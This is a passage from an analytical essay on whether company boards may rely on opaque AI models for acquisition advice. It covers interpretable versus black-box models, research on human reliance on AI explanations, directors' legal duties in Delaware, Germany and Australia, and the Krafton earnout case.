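Some omissions leave no trace in the model. Its probability of "buy" depends only on its parameters and its input text. Suppose the chief engineer privately plans to resign after the sale, and nothing in the text mentions or hints at this. The model would perform the same calculation if the engineer planned to stay, so every number in every layer would be the same. Even a perfect method of reading those numbers could not reveal the engineer's plan.

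A perfect method could show which facts in the text influenced the advice, but not which ones should have. Judging that requires a standard from outside the model. Afane and colleagues had such a standard because officials in Colorado had already written down what an adjudicator needs to know. Lawyers and accountants have checklists for acquisitions, and a company can test a model against every item on them. But no checklist covers everything that could make a particular firm a bad purchase.

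The company can ask the model what information is missing, and it may suggest useful items. But its suggestions come from the same training as its advice, so if it tends to overlook a type of risk in documents, it may also leave that risk off its list. People who know the industry have to add to the list, and some of the missing information won't be in any document. If the largest customer has decided to leave but hasn't said so in writing, the board can learn this only by asking the customer.

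## Would a simpler model or a better-recorded process solve the problem?

The pump manufacturer could avoid having to explain an opaque model by not using one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make such decisions with models they can read, such as scorecards and short lists of rules, instead of building a second model to explain an opaque one. The argument has three premises:

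1. An explanation of an opaque model only approximates it.
2. On tables of meaningful factors, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.
3. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

A perfect explanation would give the same output as the model for every input, so the company could keep the explanation and discard the model. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and Rudin argues that nobody can fully trust one that agrees with the model 90% of the time. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may rely on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret tool that predicts reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated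 with it.

This premise doesn't hold for every kind of explanation. The statement "with a pending lawsuit, the model would have rejected the firm" is incomplete as an explanation, but it can be exactly true rather than approximate, and running the model again with a lawsuit added to the input can confirm it.

The evidence on accuracy is more striking. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The program that found this list minimises

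share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize.

A readable model also makes it easier to account for outside information. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A director who can read a scorecard can see that it doesn't cover a chief engineer's plan to resign, and can consider that separately.

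Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. Under a weaker proposal, suppliers of opaque models would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A board could put that requirement in a contract without waiting for a law.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. For a given set of data, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

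R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set of models is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that a person can read. Rudin presents this as a theory, not a proof.

The same variety has an awkward consequence. Suppose the manufacturer has records of 40 past acquisitions:

| Target | Deals | Paid off |
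|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, low price | 16 | 14 |
| Fast growth, high price | 4 | 2 |
| Slow growth, low price | 4 | 2 |
| Slow growth, high price | 16 | 2 |

Four simple rules fit these records equally well, and all of them recommend buying the sensor firm, which is growing fast and has a low price:

| Buy if the target has | Correct out of 40 | Necessary factors for the sensor firm |
|---|---|---|
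| Fast growth | 32 | Growth |
| A low price | 32 | Price |
| Either one | 32 | None |
| Both | 32 | Growth and price |

Each rule is readable, but the reason the board gets depends on which one the analyst picked. A small difference in the data can change that choice. If one more of the fast-growing, expensive targets had paid off, "fast growth" and "either one" would each be right 33 times, and the other two rules 31 times.

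Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. That works if they choose before they know the target. A manager who already wants to buy a fast-growing, expensive firm could choose a model that favors fast growth and get approval, even though a model that favors a low price would have rejected the purchase. The same problem is less visible in deep networks, where two training runs can produce equally accurate networks that rely on different factors.

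### Few deals, long documents and late results

An accuracy of 80% measured on 40 deals has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With so few cases, the company could hardly show that a deep network predicts its acquisitions better than a scorecard does. This favours Rudin's conclusion, because there is no demonstrated advantage to justify the network's opacity. But the company also can't show from these records that the scorecard predicts well.

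Waiting for more data takes a long time. A court knows within two years whether someone has been arrested again, but a company may need five years to find out whether an acquisition succeeded, and markets change in the meantime. The company also never learns how the firms it chose not to buy would have performed under its ownership.

The documents are a bigger obstacle. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data that somebody has already organised into meaningful factors, and a data room holds contracts. People can sometimes convert text into such factors. For example, Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing it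 again, and the best models used only a few factors. But the grid produced many tickets about similar faults, whereas the sensor firm's data room has one clause about one customer, and a table would probably have no column for it.

Some tasks therefore seem impossible for a model that people can read. A scorecard can't work from the text of 400 contracts to find the dangerous one. Rudin answers a similar objection about images with a network that compares parts of a bird photograph with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can read the comparisons and the total, although the network still computes each similarity in layers that nobody can read. In 2018, before companies could give an LLM the contents of a data room, Rudin had not found a high-stakes application that needed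 a complete black box, but allowed that one might exist.

### Opacity as a choice

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that technical opacity is partly the deployer's responsibility, because whoever chooses the algorithm controls how opaque it is. They accept that readable models sometimes perform worse but say the loss is often small. They add that an organisation can disclose useful facts about even the most opaque system, such as its objective and training data.

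In a principal-agent problem, one party acts for another but has interests of its own. Cofone and Strandburg treat the organisations that develop or use decision systems as the agents and the public as the principal. These organisations may defend secrecy as necessary when its real benefit to them is that nobody can hold them to account.

The idea extends to a board and its executives. An executive whose bonus depends on the company's size might prefer an adviser that recommends acquisitions and can't be questioned closely. Cofone and Strandburg also compare decision systems to credence goods, which buyers can't value accurately even after using them. Advice on acquisitions fits that description because the results come late and have many causes.

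How easily the company can avoid a deep model depends on the task. If it scores acquisition targets from a table, it can use a scorecard instead of a deep network and lose little accuracy. If it wants someone to read 400 contracts, the alternative to an LLM is a team of lawyers, who cost more and take longer. Even then, the company can let the LLM read the contracts without letting it decide whether to buy.

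### A model trained to explain before it decides

Another option is to build the explanation into the decision. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open LLM, to approve or deny mortgage applications. For each application *x*, their system, LEXMA, writes reasoning *c*, then a short explanation *e*, and only then a decision *y*:

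c ~ π(c | x)

e ~ π(e | x, c)

y ~ π(y | x, c, e)

In the main stage of training, the model makes several complete attempts at each application. An attempt earns 1 if its decision matches the lender's and 0 if it doesn't, and the training program compares that reward with the group's average. If six of eight attempts match, the average is 0.75, so each successful attempt scores +0.25 and each failure −0.75. The program then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely, including the tokens of the explanation.

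The trained model matched the lenders' decisions 84.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% before training and 63.9% for GPT-5. Lenders approved about 75% of applications, so approving every application would have matched more of their decisions than GPT-5 or the untrained model did. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, did best at 88.1%. Logistic regression, the only readable method in the comparison, scored 75.2%, but it approved almost every application. Cheng and colleagues did not test the short rule lists that Rudin recommends, so this result is weak evidence against readable models.

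Three mortgage professionals each compared the trained and untrained models' explanations for ten applications, and they preferred the trained model's in 24 of the 30 comparisons. Some of that preference may reflect better decisions rather than better explanations, since the two models sometimes disagreed about the loan. The study also didn't test whether the stated reasons caused the decisions. As with other written reasoning, a fact in the input can affect the decision without being mentioned. The training reward doesn't test the reasons either, because a bad explanation followed by the right decision receives the full reward.

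A further stage of training, meant to change only the tone of messages to applicants, seems to have made the model more lenient. The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report imply that the share of applications it approved rose from about 75% to about 88%. Accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.5%, and they consider the decisions essentially unchanged. A company that adjusts the style of its adviser's memos should check whether the recommendations have changed as well.

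### What a log can establish

Good records are useful whichever model a company chooses. Cofone and Strandburg cite earlier legal research which found that people had trouble challenging automated decisions because the systems kept no audit trails. For the advice on the sensor firm, a full log would contain at least these items:

| Record | What it lets someone check later |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether a rerun uses the same parameters |
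| Complete prompt, including hidden instructions | What question the model received, and in what wording |
| The text that reached the model | Whether the customer's contract was there, or a search or summary lost it |
| Sampling settings | How much chance affected the choice of tokens |
| Every output, including repeated runs | How often the advice was "buy" |

The wording matters even when the facts stay the same. GPT-5 matched 63.9% of the mortgage decisions when Cheng and colleagues asked for a note to a loan officer, and 67.9% when they asked for a friendly note to the applicant.

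The most important sampling setting is usually the temperature, *T*. The network gives each possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If "buy" and "do not buy" have probabilities of 83% and 17% at a temperature of 1, "buy" rises to 96% at 0.5 and falls to 69% at 2. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Cheng and colleagues used 0 for their own model to keep its answers stable, but had to run GPT-5 at 1 because OpenAI's service allowed no other value. A customer who can't lower the temperature has to measure the randomness with repeated runs. Even if ten runs all return "buy", the model could still return "do not buy" up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence.

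The log should include every run, because otherwise someone could keep asking until the model gave the answer they wanted. If a model recommends buying 30% of the time, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one "buy".

A complete log records what went into the model and what came out, but not why. Suppose the adviser had been one of the four rules for past acquisitions. Whichever rule it was, the log would show that fast growth and a low price went in and "buy" came out. The log would let an analyst rerun the case, once with a higher price and once with slower growth, but it would take those two runs to identify the rule.

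Some differences in how programs reach an answer would not show up however many times they were rerun. One of the two programs described earlier checks growth first and the other checks the price first, but they give the same answer for every firm, so their logs would always match. With an open model, the company could also save every number the network computed, but someone would still have to interpret those numbers. The company cannot even rerun a closed model once the developer withdraws the version that gave the advice.

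### Advice in steps that people can check

A company can get more from its records if the model doesn't produce the whole recommendation at once. For the sensor firm, the work could have four steps:

1. List every customer with more than 10% of sales, with the page of the accounts.
2. Find any clause that lets one of them leave after the sale, with the page of the contract.
3. Estimate the chance that each of them would leave.
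4. Reduce the sales forecast accordingly, value the firm and compare the result with the price.

An accountant can check the customer's 38% share of sales, and a lawyer can check the clause. If the model uses a 30% chance of losing the customer, the expected loss is 0.38 × 0.30, or 11.4% of sales. The 30% is a judgement, and a director who knows the customer can change it to 60% and see how the valuation changes.

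If an LLM makes the final recommendation with the whole data room still in its input, the confident tone of the brochure may influence it directly, and the checked steps may have little effect. The company can prevent this by giving the final step only the checked results. A written formula could then turn them into a recommendation, which would make that step as readable as Rudin wants. The documents could still influence the advice, but only through statements that somebody can compare with a page. This design, however, ignores any fact that the steps don't cover. If the list has no question about pensions, a pension deficit will not affect the result, however clearly the documents describe it.

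People also have to use the breakdown well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and counted reliance as appropriate when a person followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Reliance was appropriate in 61.8% of trials when people saw only the overall advice, 63.1% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input, and 66.9% when they saw explanations as well. The rate rose because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice.

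### Do people catch more mistakes?

Rudin's case for readable models depends partly on people noticing when a model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do, in four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight factors. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the weights.

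People who saw a model with two visible weights were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. Seeing the weights could also make them worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The exception was the experiment in which participants wrote down their own estimates before learning about the model.

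Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they warned some participants that its combination of rooms was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Readable models can still help people find errors, since the researchers had used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. An analyst with time to study a scorecard can do the same, but a director who glances at it during a meeting may not. Directors could also write down their own view of a deal before they see the model's recommendation.

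Explanations of opaque models have a mixed record. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested them with an AI about as accurate as the participants. In earlier studies, the AI alone had been more accurate than people working with it, so anything that made people agree with it looked helpful. The 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its prediction. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

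In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the kind of text that LLMs produce. Participants with a high school education judged an LLM's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
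|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. People shown the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people shown arguments on both sides. Those shown both sides were the least likely to accept wrong answers, which is the more expensive mistake for a company about to buy a firm. But each group had only 25 people, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explaining the two most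 likely answers instead of one.

Explanations clearly helped in other cases, but they did not always improve accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with LSAT questions. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same.

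The LSAT experiment had 80 participants and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of questions right, and correctly answered 27.5% of the questions the AI got wrong. For the group given explanations written by an LLM, these figures were 72.5% and 47.5%, and it was the only group that did better than the AI alone. Explanations by human experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from the study by Bansal and colleagues, helped much less.

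One plausible reason for the difference is that everything needed to check an argument about an LSAT question is on the page, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is hard to verify. A memo on the sensor firm could resemble either task. A director can check a claim about the largest customer's contract if the memo includes the relevant page, but can't tell from the explanation alone that the memo has left the clause out.

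People seem to value being able to check an AI's conclusions. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they also saw an explanation. But the same paper cites studies of AI-assisted search in which few people inspected the sources. A company that attaches contract pages to its memo may therefore need to assign a specific person to read them before the vote.

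## May directors act on a recommendation that nobody can explain?

If the pump manufacturer buys the sensor firm and the largest customer leaves, shareholders may sue the directors who voted for the purchase. A court would look mainly at how the directors prepared for the vote, including whether anyone had read the customer's contract. Company law in Delaware, Germany and Australia does not expressly ban directors from taking advice from a model whose reasons nobody can trace. But directors who let such a model decide for them may lose the law's protection for honest mistakes.

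### What courts examine after a bad decision

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision if the directors made it in good faith, had no personal interest in it and informed themselves first. Judges usually know less about business than directors do, and they see a decision only after it has gone wrong. Shareholders also want companies to take some risks, and directors who had to pay for every failed acquisition would rarely approve any.

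In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, courts presume that directors met these conditions unless shareholders prove otherwise. Shareholders did so in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, had negotiated the company's sale at $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom. They had no valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must inform themselves of all "material information reasonably available to them", and that these directors had been grossly negligent.

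Helleringer and Möslein point out in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (2025) that the court objected to the directors' poor preparation, not to the substance of their decision. The court did not find that $55 was too low.

The case also shows how much explanation a court may want. Van Gorkom had chosen $55 after looking at whether a buyer could finance that price with borrowed money, not at what the company was worth. Nobody at the meeting asked where the figure came from. The court cared about the evidence and calculations behind the price, but it didn't need to know what Van Gorkom had been thinking. The manufacturer's directors can likewise ask where a price in an LLM's memo came from. An accountant can check the growth forecast and the valuation without tracing anything inside the network.

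Directors of Delaware companies now run less risk of paying damages for carelessness than they did in 1985, because in 1986 the state let companies use their charters to exempt directors from such damages. Many companies have done so. The exemption does not cover bad faith or disloyalty.

Germany and Australia have written their versions of the rule into statutes:

| Law | What directors must know before they decide | Who has to prove it |
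|---|---|---|
| Delaware | All material information reasonably available | Shareholders must show that the directors fell short |
| Germany, section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act | "Appropriate information" | The directors |
| Australia, section 180(2) of the Corporations Act | As much as they reasonably believe to be appropriate | The directors, on the prevailing view |

Langenbucher (2025) writes in *Ownership and Trust* that German courts have sometimes required boards to collect all available information, and that many scholars consider this too strict. A court applying that standard might ask why nobody at the manufacturer had read all 400 contracts, while a Delaware court would more likely ask whether the directors had seen the important ones.

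Australian directors must also rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. In a 2018 case that Bell quotes, a judge explained that the reasoning behind the belief need not be convincing, but that a belief with "no arguable reasoning process to support it" is not rational. Bell therefore finds it extremely doubtful that the rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation.

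The reasoning must be the director's own, so it need not match the model's. Suppose a director votes for the purchase because an accountant has confirmed the growth, the largest customer has agreed in writing to stay, and the price is below the company's own valuation. That is an arguable reasoning process even if the model recommended the purchase because of the confident tone of the seller's brochure.

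The case is harder when a director's only reason for following the recommendation is that the model is usually right. A long record of accurate predictions is a reason to believe the next one, as with weather forecasts. But a company with 40 past acquisitions can barely measure a model's accuracy, as discussed earlier, so a director would have trouble showing that such a record exists.

### Advice from people and advice from software

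Boards often act on advice they could not have produced themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees and committees. It also covers "any other person" if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expertise. None of these conditions requires directors to reconstruct how the expert reached a conclusion.

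In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over an executive's pay at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways shareholders could overcome this protection. One is to show that the board failed to consider something so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. If a lawyer had emailed the directors about the change-of-control clause, a favourable report from a bank would not excuse them for ignoring the clause.

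German courts expect directors to engage more with the advice. In the Ision case of 2011, a company's executive board had raised capital in a way that the courts later declared illegal. Its members said they had relied in good faith on a law firm, one of whose partners sat on the company's supervisory board. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this defence. According to Langenbucher, the court required board members to check that an expert's opinion was plausible given what they themselves knew. Executives who are not lawyers can do this without being able to write the opinion themselves, by asking whether it fits the facts and deals with the obvious objections.

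These rules on reliance probably do not cover a model directly. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, reads section 141(e) as written for human advisers. The Australian equivalent, section 189, presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable if the advice came from a competent employee, a professional adviser, another director or officer, or a committee. Bell notes that the expert must be a person. The director must also have assessed the advice independently, and Bell asks how a director could do that when the data and reasoning behind the advice may be unknowable.

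The section refers to an assessment "of the information or advice", and a director can assess advice to buy by comparing it with the accounts, the contracts and a separate valuation. The director still won't know the model's reasoning, but will have independently assessed its recommendation. This works less well for a bare forecast, such as a 71% chance that the purchase pays off, because the director has little to compare it with.

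Directors who fall outside section 189 lose a presumption in their favour, but they have not automatically broken their duties. The person suing still has to show that they were careless. A board that used a model sensibly could win without the presumption, though its lawyers would have to argue more points.

The simplest way to regain the protection is to put a competent person between the model and the board. A lawyer can use an LLM to search the 400 contracts, read the clauses it finds and sign a report. The directors then rely on the lawyer. Bell warns that this may not be enough if the lawyer merely passes on the model's output. Directors may need reasonable grounds to believe that the lawyer is competent in using AI as well as in law.

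The board also cannot delegate the purchase to a model. Section 198D of the Australian act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and a model is none of these. Bell leaves open whether a board would in substance be delegating to AI if it gave the task to a manager who let a model do all the work. He suggests that boards require management to report whether it used AI to prepare a recommendation, how it checked the output and whether it considers the result reliable.

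### Is opacity itself a reason to refuse the advice?

Langenbucher argues in *Ownership and Trust* that a board does not give up its authority by basing a decision on a model that nobody can explain, though some scholars think it does. Few directors know how a search engine or a satellite navigation system produces its results, but nobody thinks they give up their authority by using one. A prediction is normally one element in a decision that also involves money, strategy and the directors' own experience. Directors would give up their authority if they committed to following a model whatever it recommended, even if the model were fully explainable. The same would be true if they promised always to obey a particular person.

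Deep Knowledge Ventures came close to this with Vital, its tool for assessing biotech firms. Bell writes that Vital had observer status and no vote. But the fund's managing director said that the board had agreed not to invest in a firm without Vital's corroboration. The directors could still reject a firm that Vital favoured. Bell finds Vital's veto over investments hard to reconcile with a board's collective responsibility.

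Langenbucher proposes that, unless the board has abdicated its responsibility, the level of judicial scrutiny should depend on how far the matter is a business judgment, for which courts trust directors, and on how much of the decision the board has left to the model.

| Type of decision | AI is one input among several | The decision rests mainly on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment | Low scrutiny | Medium scrutiny |
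| Compliance with the law | Medium scrutiny | High scrutiny |

Langenbucher's example of low scrutiny is a drug company that considers funding research into protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The board needs to know how reliable the predictions are, what it would cost to test them and how much the company could earn if they are right. How AlphaFold made them matters little to the board. The chance that they are wrong is a known unknown, like the future price of a raw material, and directors routinely take such risks.

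An example of high scrutiny is a bank that lets an opaque model decide on loans. The model's developers have designed it to ignore applicants' sex, but it may use their first names as a substitute. The directors can't weigh possible discrimination against the expected profit, because they have a duty to obey the law. They need enough information to be confident that the model complies with the law, and an opaque model may not provide it.

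Buying the sensor firm is a business judgment, so it belongs in the top row of the table. Its column, left or right, depends on how much work the directors do besides reading the model's recommendation to buy. Some questions about the deal belong in the bottom row, such as whether the purchase needs approval from a competition authority. Langenbucher notes that Delaware courts look more closely at decisions to sell a company, so the sensor firm's directors may face a stricter test than the buyer's.

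The AlphaFold comparison is a little too favourable to a model that recommends acquisitions. A laboratory can test a predicted protein structure before the company spends much on it. The manufacturer can check some of the model's claims in advance, such as what a contract permits, but it can learn whether the acquisition pays off only by making it. A director who calls the model's accuracy a known unknown should therefore have some basis for estimating it.

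### Explainable models and "AI due care"

For mergers, Hacker reaches the stricter conclusion in *Explainable AI in M&A* that managers generally need an explainable model if they want the protection of the business judgment rule. Hacker argues that managers must exercise independent judgment even if a model is better than people on average. They may reject its advice when they have professional reasons, for instance because the training data came from a different kind of company. If they follow it despite clear and compelling evidence that it is wrong, they are liable, though the rule gives them a considerable margin of error. Hacker also argues that people who are not machine learning specialists can hardly tell whether a recommendation is right without some explanation.

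The need for independent judgment is a weaker argument for explainability than it looks. The customer's contract is a good reason to doubt the recommendation to buy, and a lawyer can find it without knowing anything about the model. Explanations also don't reliably help people notice mistakes. In the experiments on beer reviews and apartment prices described earlier, explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong answers or less likely to correct large errors. An explanation would help most when the model relied on something that nobody else had thought to check.

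Hacker points out that, for a merger model, recommending a purchase that fails is worse than missing one that would have succeeded, because undoing a merger is expensive. Suppose one model recommends ten purchases, of which two fail, and another recommends 20, of which six fail. The second finds 14 good deals and the first only eight, but a cautious board might still prefer the first. Hacker also advises managers to document why they chose a particular balance between accuracy and explainability, since a court may later review that choice too.

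In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) worry that opaque models undermine the reason courts defer to directors, which is that directors' decisions, even the wrong ones, are their own. That may no longer be true if an opaque system does most of the deciding. The paper therefore argues that courts should continue to defer only where AI informs human judgment rather than replacing it.

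They call the resulting standard "AI due care", an interpretation of directors' existing duty of care. Directors need not be able to read code, but they should know enough to ask where a system's data came from, what it optimises and how it could fail. They should also plan for risks before problems appear, obtain independent advice and make sure that someone can challenge the output.

Montagnani and Passador illustrate the danger with a company whose system gradually moves staff from rural areas to cities. Profits rise and the board is satisfied. Months later, a parliamentary inquiry finds that the company has excluded whole regions, and the directors cannot reconstruct who set the system's parameters or why. Much of this failure is unrelated to the network's opacity, because a person chose the target that the system optimised, and the company could have recorded that choice and mapped the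 results.

The strength of their argument depends on why courts defer to directors. If courts defer because directors understand the decision better than judges do, the case for deference is weaker when neither group understands the model. But courts also defer because judges are bad at assessing business risks in hindsight, and an opaque model does not make them better at it. This second reason still supports deference as long as the directors made their own judgment. If they only forwarded the model's answer, a court has no judgment to defer to, a point on which Montagnani and Passador, Langenbucher and Bell largely agree.

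The EU's AI Act requires documentation, risk assessments and human oversight for certain systems. It does not regulate boards directly, but it may influence what courts expect of them. Montagnani and Passador also see a risk that directors could respond by collecting certificates and reports that nobody uses, and that this paperwork would hide the fact that nobody had thought about the decision.

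### Could directors have to use AI?

A board that avoids AI might one day have to defend that choice. Helleringer and Möslein argue that directors must act on an informed basis, and that AI can find information in large amounts of data that people alone would miss. As these tools become cheaper and more accurate, directors will find it harder to justify not using them. Helleringer and Möslein expect that a duty to use AI will develop, and they call it the AI judgment rule.

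Helleringer and Möslein's main business example is Coca-Cola, which reported a 189% rise in sales from marketing decisions based on data and AI. This is weak support for a duty to use AI in acquisitions, which don't produce the many quick results that a model can learn from in an advertising campaign. Helleringer and Möslein recognise such limits. They cite research that left 70% of the variation in executives' performance unexplained, and they think intuition is more useful than prediction when events have no precedent. They also quote a 1989 Delaware judgment under which deciding how much information to collect is itself a business judgment.

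Hacker sets a higher threshold for any such duty. The model would have to outperform professionals consistently, and people would have to be able to understand and criticise its results. Hacker considers merger models far from meeting this threshold. Bell takes a middle position, suggesting that directors who have to analyse large volumes of data may increasingly benefit from asking whether they should have consulted an AI. But a board's main task is to make sure it has sufficient and reliable information, and it does not have to search everything on the internet.

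These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate finding facts from recommending a decision. A court could reasonably ask why a company with a week to read 400 contracts did not use an LLM to search them. When the LLM flags a change-of-control clause, a lawyer can open the contract and read it, so it hardly matters that nobody knows how the network found it. A duty to obtain the model's recommendation on whether to buy would be much harder to justify, because nobody can check that recommendation in the same way.

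### Human advisers are opaque too

The strongest defence of using opaque models is that boards already rely on people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. An experienced director may have a bad feeling about a seller and be unable to say why. Helleringer and Möslein describe intuition as a judgment that appears quickly, draws on long experience and has reasons that remain unconscious. Courts accept decisions based on it. An investment banker can give reasons for recommending a purchase, but no one can look inside the banker's brain to check whether those reasons produced the recommendation.

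One reply is that human experts can answer questions. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, Langenbucher imagines a board member who suspects that the data behind a forecast do not fit the company. She can ask a human expert whether this would change the forecast, and why. An opaque model may not provide an answer. An explainable model may provide a list of its variables and their weights, but the list won't help if the variables look convincing and the mistake lies elsewhere. Langenbucher concludes that the rules for outside experts do not fit AI well, because they assume a critical conversation that may not be possible with a model.

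This reply was stronger when most models used in business produced only a number. An LLM can discuss its recommendation for as long as the director likes, but its answers may not describe what produced the recommendation. The same is true of people to some extent. In the research by Plunkett and colleagues described earlier, specially trained models reported their own preferences almost as accurately as people have in the best results.

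A model is even easier to test than a banker in one respect. An analyst can give it the same data room without the clause, or with a higher price, and repeat this a hundred times, whereas a banker who has already recommended the purchase can't forget having done so and start again. But these tests only cover changes to the input. Langenbucher's board member wanted to know about the training data, and to test its effect, the developer would have to retrain the model.

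A second reply is that people can be held accountable. A lawyer who carelessly misses the clause may have to compensate the company and may lose clients or the right to practise. A model has no legal personality and can't be penalised in these ways. Bell notes that it is unclear whether the developer, the company using the system or both would be liable for its mistakes, and that claims against foreign developers raise difficult questions of jurisdiction.

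Accountability gives a lawyer a reason to be careful and the company a chance of recovering its loss, though it doesn't make the lawyer's thinking any more visible. A company could get some of the same benefits from a contract that makes the model's developer liable for certain errors. Without such a contract, the directors are relying on advice whose source bears none of the loss from a mistake.

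Human incentives can also make advice worse. Investment bankers often earn most of their fee only if the deal goes ahead. Montagnani and Passador point to *In re Del Monte Foods* (2011), in which a Delaware court criticised directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest. The two scholars expect courts to ask similar questions about AI tools whose developers have interests of their own. A board should therefore find out who supplied and configured the model. If the seller's bank did, the board should be as suspicious of the model's advice to buy as it would be of the bank's.

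The comparison with intuition also confuses directors with their advisers. Courts tolerate unexplained hunches from directors because shareholders chose them to make decisions and can replace them. Shareholders elected neither the model nor the banker. If a banker told the board to buy the sensor firm and offered only a hunch as the reason, the directors would be unwise to approve the purchase on that basis alone. They should treat an unexplained "buy" from a model in much the same way.

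### What courts have said so far

In March 2026 a Delaware court decided *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a case about a chief executive who had followed a chatbot's advice. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised an earnout, an additional payment that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum of $250 million, which it would owe if revenue reached about $150 million. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could fire them only for specified causes.

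Internal projections then showed that the studio's next game would easily trigger the earnout. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and asked ChatGPT how to take over the studio. Krafton locked the studio out of its own publishing platform, posted messages on its website and fired the three leaders. eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations".

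The court held that Krafton had broken the contract. It found that the reasons Krafton gave for the dismissals were pretexts, put Gill back in charge and extended the earnout period by the time he had been away. It left damages for later. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026) call the order sweeping in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*.

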